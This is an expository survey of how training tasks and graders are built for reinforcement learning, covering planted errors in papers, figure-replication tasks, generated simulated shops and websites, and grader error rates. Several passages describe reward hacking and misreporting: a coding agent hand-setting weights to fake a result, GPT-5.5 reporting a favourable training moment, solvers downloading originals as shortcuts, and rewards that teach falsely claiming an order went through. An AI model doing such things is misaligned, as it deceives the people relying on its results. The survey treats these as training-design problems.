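Suppose a paper claims that a tutoring programme raises pupils' maths scores, based on a trial that picked half of 120 pupils at random for tutoring. The builder chooses this claim and rewrites the methods section so that teachers nominate the pupils to be tutored. The trial no longer supports the claim, since teachers may have nominated pupils who were already improving. The builder also edits the abstract, because a leftover mention of a randomised trial would reveal the change. It then records every altered passage and explains why the claim is now unsupported.

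*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao et al., 2025) automated this procedure on 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A language model reads each paper's source file, lists the paper's main falsifiable claims and writes one error for each claim. It is instructed to make each error a conceptual flaw that fits the surrounding text and that a reader could detect from the paper alone. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did this for all the papers, and the pipeline then discarded most of their errors.

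| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| As first written | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After a check that the change is a real error | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After the model rejects those it considers too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| After matching the altered passage to the source file | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| After a fresh copy of the model fails to find the error | 1,560 | 632 |
| After the altered paper compiles to a PDF | 1,287 | 468 |

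Keeping one error per paper for each model left 713 altered papers, 448 from Gemini and 265 from GPT-5.

The check that planted errors are real errors removed only about 1% of them. A fresh copy of the model that wrote the error does the checking, and its tasks include rejecting changes that merely point out a limitation the paper already had. People examined 59 errors from each model and judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's valid. Some of the invalid ones were restated limitations, which the check should have caught.

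Having a fresh copy of the model search for errors makes the benchmark hard, but it would be a crude way to choose training tasks. GRPO needs errors that some rollouts find and others miss. A single attempt can't show whether the model finds an error one time in five or never, so a builder would need several attempts at each error.

The solver in FLAWS may return up to ten passages, ranked by importance and limited in length so that it can't highlight the whole paper. It succeeds if any of them matches a recorded passage, either in wording or according to a language model. This scoring agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases. GPT-5 did best, finding 9.0% of the errors with its first guess and 39.1% with ten, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found 19.8% with ten. Much stronger models have appeared since. The scoring checks only where the error is, so a solver that picks the right passage for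 the wrong reason still gets credit.

### Charging for false alarms

Ten free guesses are reasonable in a test meant to help human reviewers, but as a training reward they would teach the solver to always make ten guesses. Suppose instead that a solver earns 1 for flagging the planted error, loses 0.25 for every other passage it flags, and gets 0 if it flags nothing. Four rollouts on the altered tutoring paper might go like this:

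| What the rollout flags | Score | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| The planted error only | 1 | +1.70 |
| The planted error and five other passages | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| Nothing | 0 | −0.24 |
| One wrong passage | −0.25 | −0.73 |

The second rollout found the error, but training discourages it as strongly as the fourth, which missed it. The penalty for a wrong flag determines how confident the solver should be before flagging a passage. If the solver estimates that a passage has probability p of being the planted error, the expected reward for flagging it is p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.2. With a penalty of c, the threshold is c / (1 + c), so a penalty of 1 would raise it to 0.5.

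If every paper contains a planted error, the 0.25 penalty for a wrong flag isn't enough to discourage guessing. A solver whose best guess is right 30% of the time averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.125 per paper by guessing, which beats staying silent, so it learns to flag something in every paper. If half the papers are clean copies, where any flag loses 0.25, the average falls to −0.0625. The solver then does better by staying silent unless it can tell a sound paper from a damaged one. Clean copies of the same papers are especially useful because a solver that flags group assignment in every education study gains 1 on the altered tutoring paper but loses 0.25 on the original.

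Current models comment freely when nothing discourages them. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of them but made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were right.

Some of Litvak's errors also have no location to report. His first set was too easy, so he made it harder by deleting information as well as altering it, for example by removing the sentence that explained how the authors calculated their main measure. Together, the systems caught 93 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. A reward based on matching passages needs a different rule for deletions, since the solver has to name what is missing.

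### An audit with clean and altered copies

The most careful test of this kind so far is *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026). Zubeldia and colleagues took 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all newer than the training data of the models they used. They made four copies of each preprint, one clean and three with four errors each. The errors involve citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues such as a contradiction between methods and results. Each type appears in a subtle, a clear and a blatant form. For example, a subtle numerical error changes the second decimal place of a number between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one makes percentages add up to more than 100.

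This produced 357 errors. Three language models from different companies voted on whether each review had caught the errors. The reviewers included single models given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions, the coding agent Claude Code, and Skepthical, a system the team built. Skepthical runs code to check numbers, uses algebra software to check equations, and downloads cited papers.

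| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, long instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
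| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Changing the instructions more than tripled Gemini's detection rate on astrophysics, with the same model and the same errors. A builder that chooses tasks by difficulty, and measures difficulty with a short prompt, may therefore label an error as hard when the solver did not look for it.

Misquoted citations were the hardest errors to find in astrophysics papers. Skepthical found 46.7% of them, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, according to its logs. On machine learning papers, where the models probably know the literature better, the long instructions raised three other systems to Skepthical's level or slightly above it.

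Most systems had low false-positive rates on the clean copies, where a false positive is a criticism that the adjudicators judged clearly false. On astrophysics papers, the rate was below 9% for all but two small models. Criticisms of mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% judged false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged these criticisms, which could favour Skepthical in the comparison.

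### Grading errors by how much they matter

In the audit, severity describes how obvious an error is within its type. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) instead rate errors by how close they are to the main claims of the paper being altered. When they first asked a model to contradict random sentences, some changes contradicted a claim in the abstract and others a minor implementation detail. They therefore have a model draw a graph that links each paper's claims, evidence and methods. An error at distance 0 contradicts a main claim, and one at distance 3 is three links away from a main claim.

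Their October 2026 benchmark contains 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from five conferences, with one contradiction in each altered copy. Their own review system, which reads the paper three times before writing its review, found more than 70% of the distance-0 errors, about four times as many as the next-best system. An error counted as found if any of the system's four attempts at the paper succeeded. Part of its lead came from using Claude while the other systems used GPT models, but it still did much better than one of those systems when they switched that system to the same Claude model.

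Detection generally fell with distance, which suggests the graph captures something about importance. A reward could use the scale, giving more for finding an error that contradicts the main claim than for finding a wrong detail. Without such weighting, a solver could get as much reward for finding small inconsistencies as for finding the error that invalidates the paper.

### Clues in the wording and copies on the web

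If the tutoring paper has long, technical sentences and the altered one reads like a chatbot's summary, a solver can find the error by its style, without understanding trials. Teo and colleagues asked people to rate 50 of their contradictions. The raters found that 34% didn't flow from the neighbouring sentences, but only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. In FLAWS, the human annotators noticed no surface inconsistencies.

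These checks test whether people notice a difference, but reinforcement learning can exploit clues that people miss. It is safer to rewrite both the sound text and the flawed text. In *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026), a model extracts an experiment from a published paper and describes it in about 1,050 words. The model then changes a median of 2% of that text to introduce a flaw. Both versions therefore come from a model, and a separate check rejects pairs with unnatural wording or other clues to which version is flawed.

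The original paper reveals the error more directly, because a solver with web access can download it, compare it with the altered copy and report the difference. Teo and colleagues acknowledge that this would work on their benchmark. Choosing recent papers, as Xi and Zubeldia's teams did, protects only against a solver that remembers the original. In the audit, Claude Code had access to the preprint server but didn't download any papers, which suggests that it didn't take this shortcut either. In training, however, a solver that found the shortcut once by chance would be rewarded for it, as it would be for using fixes left in a repository's history.

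Cutting off the solver's network access also works here for most errors, but the solver needs the cited papers to check for a misquoted citation. The builder can supply those papers in advance, leaving out the original version of the altered paper and any later paper that repeats its results.

### Real errors that the builder did not record

The calculation for clean copies assumed that they contained no mistakes. If a solver correctly reports a mistake in one, it loses 0.25. The audit gives an idea of how often this could happen. Skepthical raised 106 criticisms of the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and a reward that penalized every criticism of a clean copy would have penalized all of them. The adjudicators judged only about three clearly false, and either confirmed the rest or found them ambiguous.

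The same problem affects collections of real errors. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, describes SPOT, which contains 91 errors that authors acknowledged in 83 papers. SPOT counts any report outside that list as false, although at least one such report is documented to have been correct. A solver trained with this scoring would learn to guess which errors the builder recorded and not to report others.

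One remedy is to have judges examine each unmatched report, as the audit did, but this adds considerable cost per rollout. Another is to ask an easier question, as in Tampered ML, where the model sees the original and altered experiments side by side and chooses the sounder one. Existing flaws in the original don't affect the comparison because both versions share them, so the original is the right answer as long as the change made the experiment worse.

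A model choosing between two designs has a 50% chance of guessing right, so Ebadian and colleagues show each pair of designs in both orders and give credit only if the model is right both times, which lowers the chance to 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on 1,858 pairs, after the team had removed pairs that a panel of models found easy. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 66% when each order counted separately but 43% when both had to be right. The models often preferred the flawed design because it looked more specific or followed common practice. Human reviewers estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid, so bad labels could account for some of the models' mistakes.

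### Training on planted errors

Nearly all of these datasets are tests, and few published studies train on planted errors in papers. The clearest example is *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). It used eight language models to plant errors in 220 papers selected for talks at leading AI conferences, and kept more than ten valid errors per paper on average. It used 5,161 altered examples from two conferences for training and sections of papers from a third for testing.

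The solver first learned to imitate the recorded descriptions of the errors and then trained with GRPO. Its reward was

r = 0.6 × precision + 0.4 × conciseness + penalties

where precision measures how well the report matches the recorded errors, and both scores run from 0 to 1. An empty answer costs 0.8 and an incorrectly formatted one 0.5.

Tu and colleagues measured success with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that match a planted one. When each model could report only one error, Qwen3-14B, a small open model, rose from 18.5 to 44.7 after imitation and to 55.8 after reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.6. So training on planted errors can make a small model much better at finding planted errors of the same kind in new papers.

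However, the reward encourages the solver to report an error in every paper, even one that has none, because a short, wrong report earns up to 0.4 while an empty answer loses 0.8. The same language model also assigned the training rewards and graded the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this model scores highly.

In Zubeldia and colleagues' audit, the resulting detector found 2.3% of the errors in astrophysics and 2.8% in machine learning, the field it had trained on. It and another small model, which was trained on human reviews, had the highest false-positive rates. The detector had to review whole papers, where errors were much sparser than in the altered sections it trained on, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, its gain from training nearly disappeared on errors planted by another team, so it may not carry over to errors that occur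 naturally.

### From planted errors to natural ones

Teo and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They ran their review system on withdrawn papers whose authors had explained what was wrong. It matched the authors' explanation in 16% of cases, or 26% when a similar criticism counted, compared with over 70% for the most serious planted errors. The gap arises partly because the withdrawn papers are mostly theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning, and partly because some explanations are vague. One author blamed "a flaw in Lemma 9". The system had questioned that lemma, but the strict judge didn't count it as a match. The three competing systems also did poorly, with at most 9% on the strict measure.

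*SoundnessBench* (2026) shows a similar difference in research proposals. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of 100 sound proposals, but only 1% after the researchers planted serious flaws in them. It was still too lenient towards weak proposals with subtler, naturally occurring flaws. A solver could therefore do very well on planted flaws while missing many of the flaws reviewers care about.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, planted mistakes in chains of reasoning rather than papers and trained models by imitation to correct them. The models hardly improved at correcting their own mistakes, even when the planted ones covered the same kinds of error well. Sometimes a model flagged its mistake and then repeated it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between planted mistakes and the ones models make themselves.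 Reinforcement learning on planted errors might do better than imitation.

Nobody knows the natural mix of errors in published papers, which makes it hard to plant the right ones. Litvak sampled his planted errors evenly across categories and warns that the errors AI systems miss could be the most common or important ones in real papers. *SciReview* has experts in each field plant the errors and write the explanations, which may produce more natural mistakes but gives up automation. Collections of natural errors such as SPOT are too small to train on, but they could be used to test a solver trained on planted errors. Tu and colleagues tested their trained detectors only on more planted errors, so it is still unknown whether this training helps a model find natural ones.

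### Replicating a figure

A builder can also hide a paper's result and ask the solver to reproduce it. This avoids the question of whether a planted error is natural, because the solver does the research instead of looking for a change. The hard part is then grading, because the grader must decide whether an attempt counts as a fair replication.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, August 2026) introduced Replica, a collection of 310 such tasks built from 100 well-known papers. For each task, Gemini 2.5 Pro finds a results figure and removes it from the PDF, and a person checks the outcome. The solver gets the rest of the paper, internet access, one-seventh of a high-end graphics processor and 60 minutes. Many of the original experiments needed far more computing, so the solver has to design a smaller version that tests the same claim.

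Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate marking scheme, or rubric, for each task. It doesn't see the hidden figure, which keeps it from rewarding details such as the range of an axis. Each rubric covers five things:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- whether it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the solver used its computing budget
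- whether it worked honestly

The grader is a coding agent running GPT-5.5. It has the original figure, the solver's code and a full log of the attempt, and it can rerun the code. It gives each of the five a score from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average.

During training, the grader scores each rollout three times and judges how much each step contributed. The training then gives useful steps more weight and the rest less, keeping the total the same, whereas ordinary GRPO gives every word in a rollout the same advantage. For example, two steps of equal length might get weights of 1.5 and 0.5.

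### How far the rubric agrees with people

Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings of solvers' attempts from 20 people who had a PhD or were working towards one. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, (1 + τ) / 2 is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order.

| Comparison | τ | Pairs in the same order |
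|---|---|---|
| The rubric grader with itself on a second run | 0.66 | 83% |
| One person with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| The rubric grader with people | 0.19 | 60% |
| A grader with one general prompt, with people | 0.15 | 58% |

The team picked tasks on which the two graders disagreed most, so agreement with people may be higher on typical tasks. The rubric grader is still only slightly closer to human judgment than the grader with a general prompt. Its clearer advantage is consistency, since the general grader needs eight runs to reduce its noise to the level the rubric grader reaches in three. But averaging more runs removes only random variation. If the rubric systematically rewards something that people don't value, averaging makes the solver learn it more reliably.

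### Faraday's results

The trained solver, Faraday, is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. It plans the work and can hand programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs the much larger GPT-5.5. Faraday trained on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers. The other 68 tasks come from papers that apply AI to sciences such as chemistry and weather forecasting, and Faraday did not train on any tasks of this kind.

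Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had seen in training, and on 60% of the held-out tasks. Its average held-out score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Rewriting GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times using the grader's feedback barely narrowed the gap, so Faraday seems to have learned something in training that a better prompt couldn't easily supply.

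In one logged task, the solver had to train a small neural network to produce a regular signal, and the first attempt failed. Faraday's coding agent began to set the network's weights by hand, which would have produced the right figure without testing anything. Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. When GPT-5.5 worked alone, it steered the network towards the answer and reported the result from a favourable moment in training. However, Falck and colleagues chose these examples from the attempts where Faraday had its largest leads.

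The held-out tasks use new papers but the same kind of rubric and grader that Faraday trained on, so part of its lead could come from learning what the grader scores highly. A study with human judges partly addresses this concern. The judges preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons, when chance would give about 14, but these were again cases where the grader had already given Faraday a strong lead. The study supports the grader's scores in clear cases, and Falck and colleagues say it can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average.

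In Replica, too, the solver could find the answer online, because it has internet access and the hidden figure is in the published paper. The main defence is that the grader reads the log and can mark the solver down for dishonesty. Honesty makes up only a fifth of the score, but a figure copied without a real experiment should lose marks elsewhere too.

A failed replication is also hard to interpret. Faraday failed to replicate several papers whose results Falck and colleagues are confident are sound, and 60 minutes on part of one processor is often too little to determine whether a result is correct. If an original result were wrong, a solver that honestly reported a different figure would lose marks, just as a solver loses marks for reporting a real error that the builder never recorded.

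## Writing simulated tools and websites from documents

Many kinds of office work leave no public history for a builder to replay. Nobody publishes an online shop's database from just before a customer placed an order, or an airline's booking system from just before a passenger changed flights. To train a solver on such work, the builder writes a small imitation of the software, fills it with invented records and sets tasks inside it. The builder has no programmer's fix or original paper to use as an answer key, so it must also establish what a correct result looks like and whether the solver can reach it.

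### From a scenario to a working shop

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe Agent World Model, a pipeline from February 2026 that wrote 1,000 such worlds from little more than the names of 100 popular websites. It has five stages, which for an online shop would go like this:

1. **Scenario.** A language model describes the shop. A filter keeps only applications in which users create and change records, since a news site would give the solver nothing to do but read.
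2. **Tasks.** The model writes ten things a user might want, such as buying a wireless mouse for under $30.
3. **Database.** It designs the tables these tasks need and fills them with sample records, including a mouse at the right price.
4. **Interface.** It writes tools, such as one that searches for products and one that places an order, as Python code that reads and changes the database. The solver can act only through these tools.
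5. **Verification.** It writes code that compares the database before and after an attempt. For the mouse, this code would look for a new order containing the right product.

A second language model then judges the attempt from its log and the results of that comparison. If any code crashes, the pipeline returns the error message to the model that wrote the code, up to five times. An average world has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and costs about 57 cents. Labs pay many times more for a copy of a website, although such a copy has pages to look at and these worlds have only tools.

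Running without a crash is a low standard, since a world that meets it can still have bugs. Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of the worlds. One found bugs in 74% of them and judged 14.0% of the tasks to be blocked, while the other found bugs in 83% and judged 11.5% of the tasks to be blocked. In EnvScaler, a similar collection of 191 worlds, both models judged about half the tasks to be blocked.

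### Fixing the answer before the world

Agent World Model writes the task first and then tries to build a world in which it is possible. Other systems write the solution first. *AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) takes the documentation for a set of tools, picks a chain of tools in which the output of one can feed the next, writes a task around the chain, and runs the chain on the starting database. The resulting database is the answer key, and the solver earns a reward of 1 only if its own final database is identical. Running the chain shows that the task has at least one solution, but requiring an exact match also fails a solver that leaves a harmless extra record.

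*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, Amazon, September 2026) goes further and writes a blueprint of the solution before any data exists. In the paper's example, a purchasing manager asks whether the company's Asia-Pacific vendors are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". The blueprint sets out the steps: select the right deliveries, calculate how many arrived on time, find the target in a policy table and compare the two. The builder then writes the tables and adds traps, such as a second target of 85% that applies to a different measure, and a delivery log that shows only 50 rows at a time, although 96 are relevant.

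Finally, the pipeline runs the blueprint's steps on the finished tables. It calculates that 78 of the 96 deliveries, or 81.25%, were on time, against a target of 90%. This figure becomes the answer key, replacing any number the model proposed while writing. The pipeline also checks for traps that change the answer and for a second, equally defensible answer.

Noronha and colleagues compared the results with tasks written by human experts and by Agent World Model for the same seven tools. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each task eight times, and a task counted as hard if its average score was below 0.3 and easy if it was at least 0.8.

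| Source of the tasks | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% |
| Agent World Model | 4.0% | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| AutoGym, easier settings | 10.0% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
| AutoGym, harder settings | 39.0% | 10.0% | 51.0% |

The harder settings use vaguer questions, more steps and more traps. They may be worse for training, because the easier settings put over three times as large a share of tasks in the middle band, where GRPO has mixed results to learn from. Whether they are worse depends on how many of the hard tasks Claude solved once or twice in eight attempts, which these bands don't show.

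A builder can also create the environment before looking for tasks in it. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), a model queries the finished application's database and browses its pages before proposing a task. The agents in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, explore environments and then write tasks with marking schemes. SPADE also writes environments from documents.

In the simplest case, the builder writes questions rather than a simulated world. Webscale-RL, by Cen and colleagues, turns web documents into questions with answers, so the solver's only action is to reply. *ARES* (2026) adds a weighted marking scheme for each question and checks that the question makes sense without the document, that the answer is faithful to the document, and that the wording doesn't give the answer away. These tasks take few resources to make and can't crash, but they don't let the solver practise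 acting, seeing what happened and recovering from a mistake.

### Half of the tasks could not be done

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often generated websites work. They had language models write 500 sites in six fields, including shopping, banking and healthcare, with 6,842 tasks in total. Only 48.6% of the tasks were possible to complete.

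In the worked example, the task is to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The generated shop looks normal but has four faults. It has no route to the cart. The mouse costs $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changes what the page shows without changing the stored cart. The success test requires an order marked as placed, but no button can create one. A link checker would catch only the missing route.

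Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of finding and repairing such faults. They also hand-labelled 1,286 defects to see how many each method caught.

| Method | Tasks that can be done | Tasks people completed | Labelled defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 48.6% | 36.9% | none |
| Fixed rules | 53.2% | 27.2% | 39.4% |
| One GPT-4 review | 70.4% | 54.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote of five reviews | 79.6% | 69.1% | 73.6% |
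| AutoGen, a general multi-agent framework | 88.7% | 89.2% | 79.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 94.8% | 91.4% | 87.2% |

The rules check for dead links, unreachable pages and fields missing from the database. Their fault reports were almost always correct, but they missed most of the broken workflows, and people completed fewer tasks after the rule-based repairs than before. A single GPT-4 review found more, but 8.9% of its repairs changed things that weren't broken.

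The full method first turns each site into a structured description of its pages, links, records and tasks, including every button that changes stored data and the fields it may change. After the rule checks, four GPT-4 reviewers examine page structure, content, consistency between pages, and whether the tasks can be done. When one reviewer finds a fault, the others recheck only what it affects. If a page is missing, for example, the feasibility reviewer rechecks the tasks that need it. The system makes repairs in order of dependence, so it restores the cart page before the checkout is tested. A task passes when the system finds a sequence of actions that meets the task's success test. For the mouse purchase, that sequence goes through the home page, search results, product page, cart, checkout and confirmation.

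Three rounds of this raised the share of workable tasks to 90.7%, and the whole process took 18 minutes per site. Because the method's own feasibility check also produced the headline figure of 94.8%, Zhang and colleagues wrote a second search program, which gave 92.9%, and replayed some of the tasks themselves, which gave 91.7%.

They then trained a solver in the sites, a network with under 10 million parameters, using PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives. The solver learned poorly on the raw sites, and giving it credit for partial progress helped only a little. It learned better on verified sites, even when the only reward came at the end. When trained on verified sites with partial credit, it completed 58.7% of tasks on sites it had never seen, compared with 42.6% without partial credit. Removing only the feasibility reviewer cut the result to 38.5%.

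In another experiment, they put one kind of defect at a time back into the verified sites and retrained the solver. The most common defects in raw sites, such as placeholder text and malformed dates, did modest harm. Missing submit buttons and unreachable forms were rarer but did the most harm. A builder that tries to minimise the total number of defects could therefore spend most of its effort on defects that do only modest harm.

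### Why an impossible task can be worse than a wasted one

Under GRPO, an impossible task can teach the solver bad behavior if its rollouts get different scores. If they all get the same score, the solver learns nothing from the task. Agent World Model gives 0.1 for partial completion. Suppose the shop's order button is broken and the judge gives 0.1 to two rollouts out of eight and 0 to the rest. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so those two rollouts each get an advantage of +1.73. Two real passes would get the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which cancels the size of the reward. If the two rollouts got their 0.1 by telling the user that the order had gone through, the solver learns to make that false claim.

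PPO has a different weakness because it compares each attempt's score with a learned prediction based on what the solver can see. A broken shop looks like a working one, so the prediction is about the same for both. A flawless attempt in the broken shop scores below the prediction, so PPO discourages the same clicks that it rewards in the working one.

Intermittent faults can mislead GRPO too. In AutoForge, GPT-4.1 plays a customer who talks to the solver, and it sometimes gives wrong details or leaves something out. One rollout may then fail even though the solver did everything right, while another passes because its customer made no mistake. Cai and colleagues use a language model to find the spoiled rollouts and exclude them from the update. Without this step, the reward began to decline late in training. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 as the customer, the trained solver's score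 on a set of telecom support tasks rose from 76.3% to 90.4%, so the customer had caused many of the solver's apparent failures.

Wang and colleagues use a separate verdict for faults in the simulated world, which they report in about 4% of cases during training. But their reward formula assigns that verdict a reward of 0, the same as a failure by the solver.

Impossible tasks also distort selection by difficulty, because they look like the hardest tasks. Before repairs, about 200 (57%) of the 350 tasks from AutoGym's harder settings counted as hard. After three rounds of repair and the removal of 70 tasks, about 109 hard tasks remained, and the number of easy ones had risen from 105 to about 143. Much of the original difficulty had come from broken worlds and wrong answer keys. Wang and colleagues report that their solvers never completed 24% to 28% of the training tasks, and take this as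 evidence that the tasks are challenging. If 11.5% to 14% of the tasks are blocked, as their judges estimated, roughly half of the unsolved ones may be impossible.

An impossible task can be useful if the builder knows that it is impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a way to make such tasks. The method runs several agents on a solvable task, finds the tools that every successful attempt used, and removes those tools. The paper uses these tasks to test whether agents notice they are impossible, but a trainer could also reward a solver for reporting that a task can't be done. Some of these tasks may still be solvable, by a route that none of the agents took.

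### When an original exists

Checking is much easier when the builder copies software that already works, as in replication training. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026), a coding agent rewrote existing game and physics simulators in faster code. Given the same random seed and actions, the new version must produce the same observations and rewards at every step, though physics simulations may differ within a small tolerance.

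The agent tests individual components first, then combinations of them, then whole episodes. When it compared only whole episodes for a simulated running robot, it failed after 42 rounds. It could see that the two versions diverged but couldn't find the causes, which included a force with the wrong sign. When it also tested components, it finished in five rounds. As a last check, Karten and colleagues train a solver in one version and measure its score in the other.

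The translations cost between $0.05 and about $6 each. Training in the largest, a Pokémon battle simulator, was about 22,000 times faster than in the original, mainly because the new version runs thousands of battles at once on a graphics processor. A Game Boy emulator was only 50% faster. Karten and colleagues report that all five translations matched their originals, though the match is doubtful for the running robot. They allowed an average difference of 100 points, and solvers trained in the new version scored 107 points higher in the old one.

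One of the five, a Pokémon card game, had no original simulator. The team extracted the rules from official web pages, built a slow version in Python and then translated it into a fast one. Comparing the two could confirm that the fast version matched the slow one, but not that the slow one followed the real rules. An early attempt had used the rules of a different card game, and the team had to check the rules separately to correct it.

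The same idea works for some everyday software. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) converts real tool servers into Python functions and uses tests to correct the functions. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares its imitation of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded uses of the real tools, half of which failed. Including failures is sensible because a simpler imitation gave generic error messages where Lark returns specific codes. A solver needs those codes to work out what went wrong.

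### Clean worlds and real software

There is still only limited evidence that skills learned in generated environments transfer to real software. Zhang and colleagues tested their small model on three established web-task benchmarks without further training.

| Training | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Verified sites, reward only at the end | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
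| Verified sites, credit for progress | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

Verified sites helped on all three benchmarks, though the first step on WebArena, the most realistic of them, is within the margin of error. All three are simulations that researchers built by hand. Wang and colleagues tested their models on MCP-Universe, a benchmark that is closer to real use because it runs on real tool servers. After training in 526 generated worlds, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 6.7% to 11.2%, or from 12 to 20 of the 179 tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model gained one task. On another test of tool use, the larger model gained 26.7 points on the simplest tasks and 1.1 on the hardest.

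Three projects bear on whether builders should aim for more worlds or better ones, but they differ in too many ways for their results to settle the question. Wang and colleagues found that training on only ten worlds made their smallest model much worse, while 100 helped and 526 helped more. Cai and colleagues also used only ten worlds, but with a larger model and over 1,000 difficult tasks, and saw gains even on unfamiliar tools in Chinese. *Fara-1.5* builds six detailed applications, including email and a calendar, and argues that shallow worlds add little however many rollouts they produce.

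Generated worlds are also tidier than real ones. Li and colleagues warn that they tend to simplify real problems and repeat templates, so a solver can adapt to the templates. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites reports of bugs in real tools that a builder would be unlikely to invent, such as a filter with a misleading description that silently returns every record. A solver trained where filters always work has no reason to learn to check how many records they return.

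Worlds with a single planted fault have a related problem. If the only odd thing in a simulated server is the cause of the failure, the solver can succeed by fixing the first odd thing it sees. A real server may have a dozen old warnings unrelated to the failure, and the same habit would lead the solver to change harmless settings. Agent World Model provides some evidence of a bad habit of this general kind. Its tasks are all meant to be possible with the tools provided, and its reward penalises refusals. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on questions that test whether a model resists inventing tool calls fell from 76.4% to 70.8%, though scores for the other two sizes barely changed.

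AutoGym tries to make its worlds less tidy by adding traps, such as outdated records and rules that don't apply, which the solver has to ignore. These traps have to look natural for the same reason that planted errors in papers do. A language model that rated AutoGym's worlds marked down their realism mainly because some of the traps fitted in badly.

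## Writing the grader and testing whether it can be trusted

A builder has to produce a grader along with each task. How much the grader's errors harm training depends on how often they happen and on whether the solver can learn to cause them.

### How grader errors change the score

Suppose a solver gets a task right with probability p. The grader passes wrong attempts at a rate a, the false acceptance rate, and fails correct attempts at a rate b, the false rejection rate. A correct attempt then passes with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a, so the expected score is

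p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses J for the factor 1 − a − b, which measures how much of a real improvement shows up in the score. A perfect grader has a J of 1.

A strict grader with a = 0.05 and b = 0.40 has a J of 0.55. So does a lenient grader for the same task with a = 0.40 and b = 0.05.

| | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
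| Expected score if the solver is right 20% of the time | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Expected score if it is right 60% of the time | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Share of passes that are wrong, at 20% | 25% | 63% |
| Advantage of correct over wrong attempts, at 20% | 1.50 | 1.10 |

When the solver improves from 20% to 60%, both graders' scores rise by only 0.22, although the true improvement is 0.40. The last row uses a result from Rad and colleagues that under GRPO, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong attempts is J divided by the standard deviation of the scores. When the solver succeeds 20% of the time, a perfect grader would give a gap of 2.5, and the lenient grader gives a weaker signal than the other grader. At 60%, the lenient grader gives the stronger signal of the two.

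Builders aim for hard tasks, so false acceptance is usually the more harmful error. At a 2% success rate, four out of five passes are wrong even with the strict grader. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, cites an experiment in which a model learning to program scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J held at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

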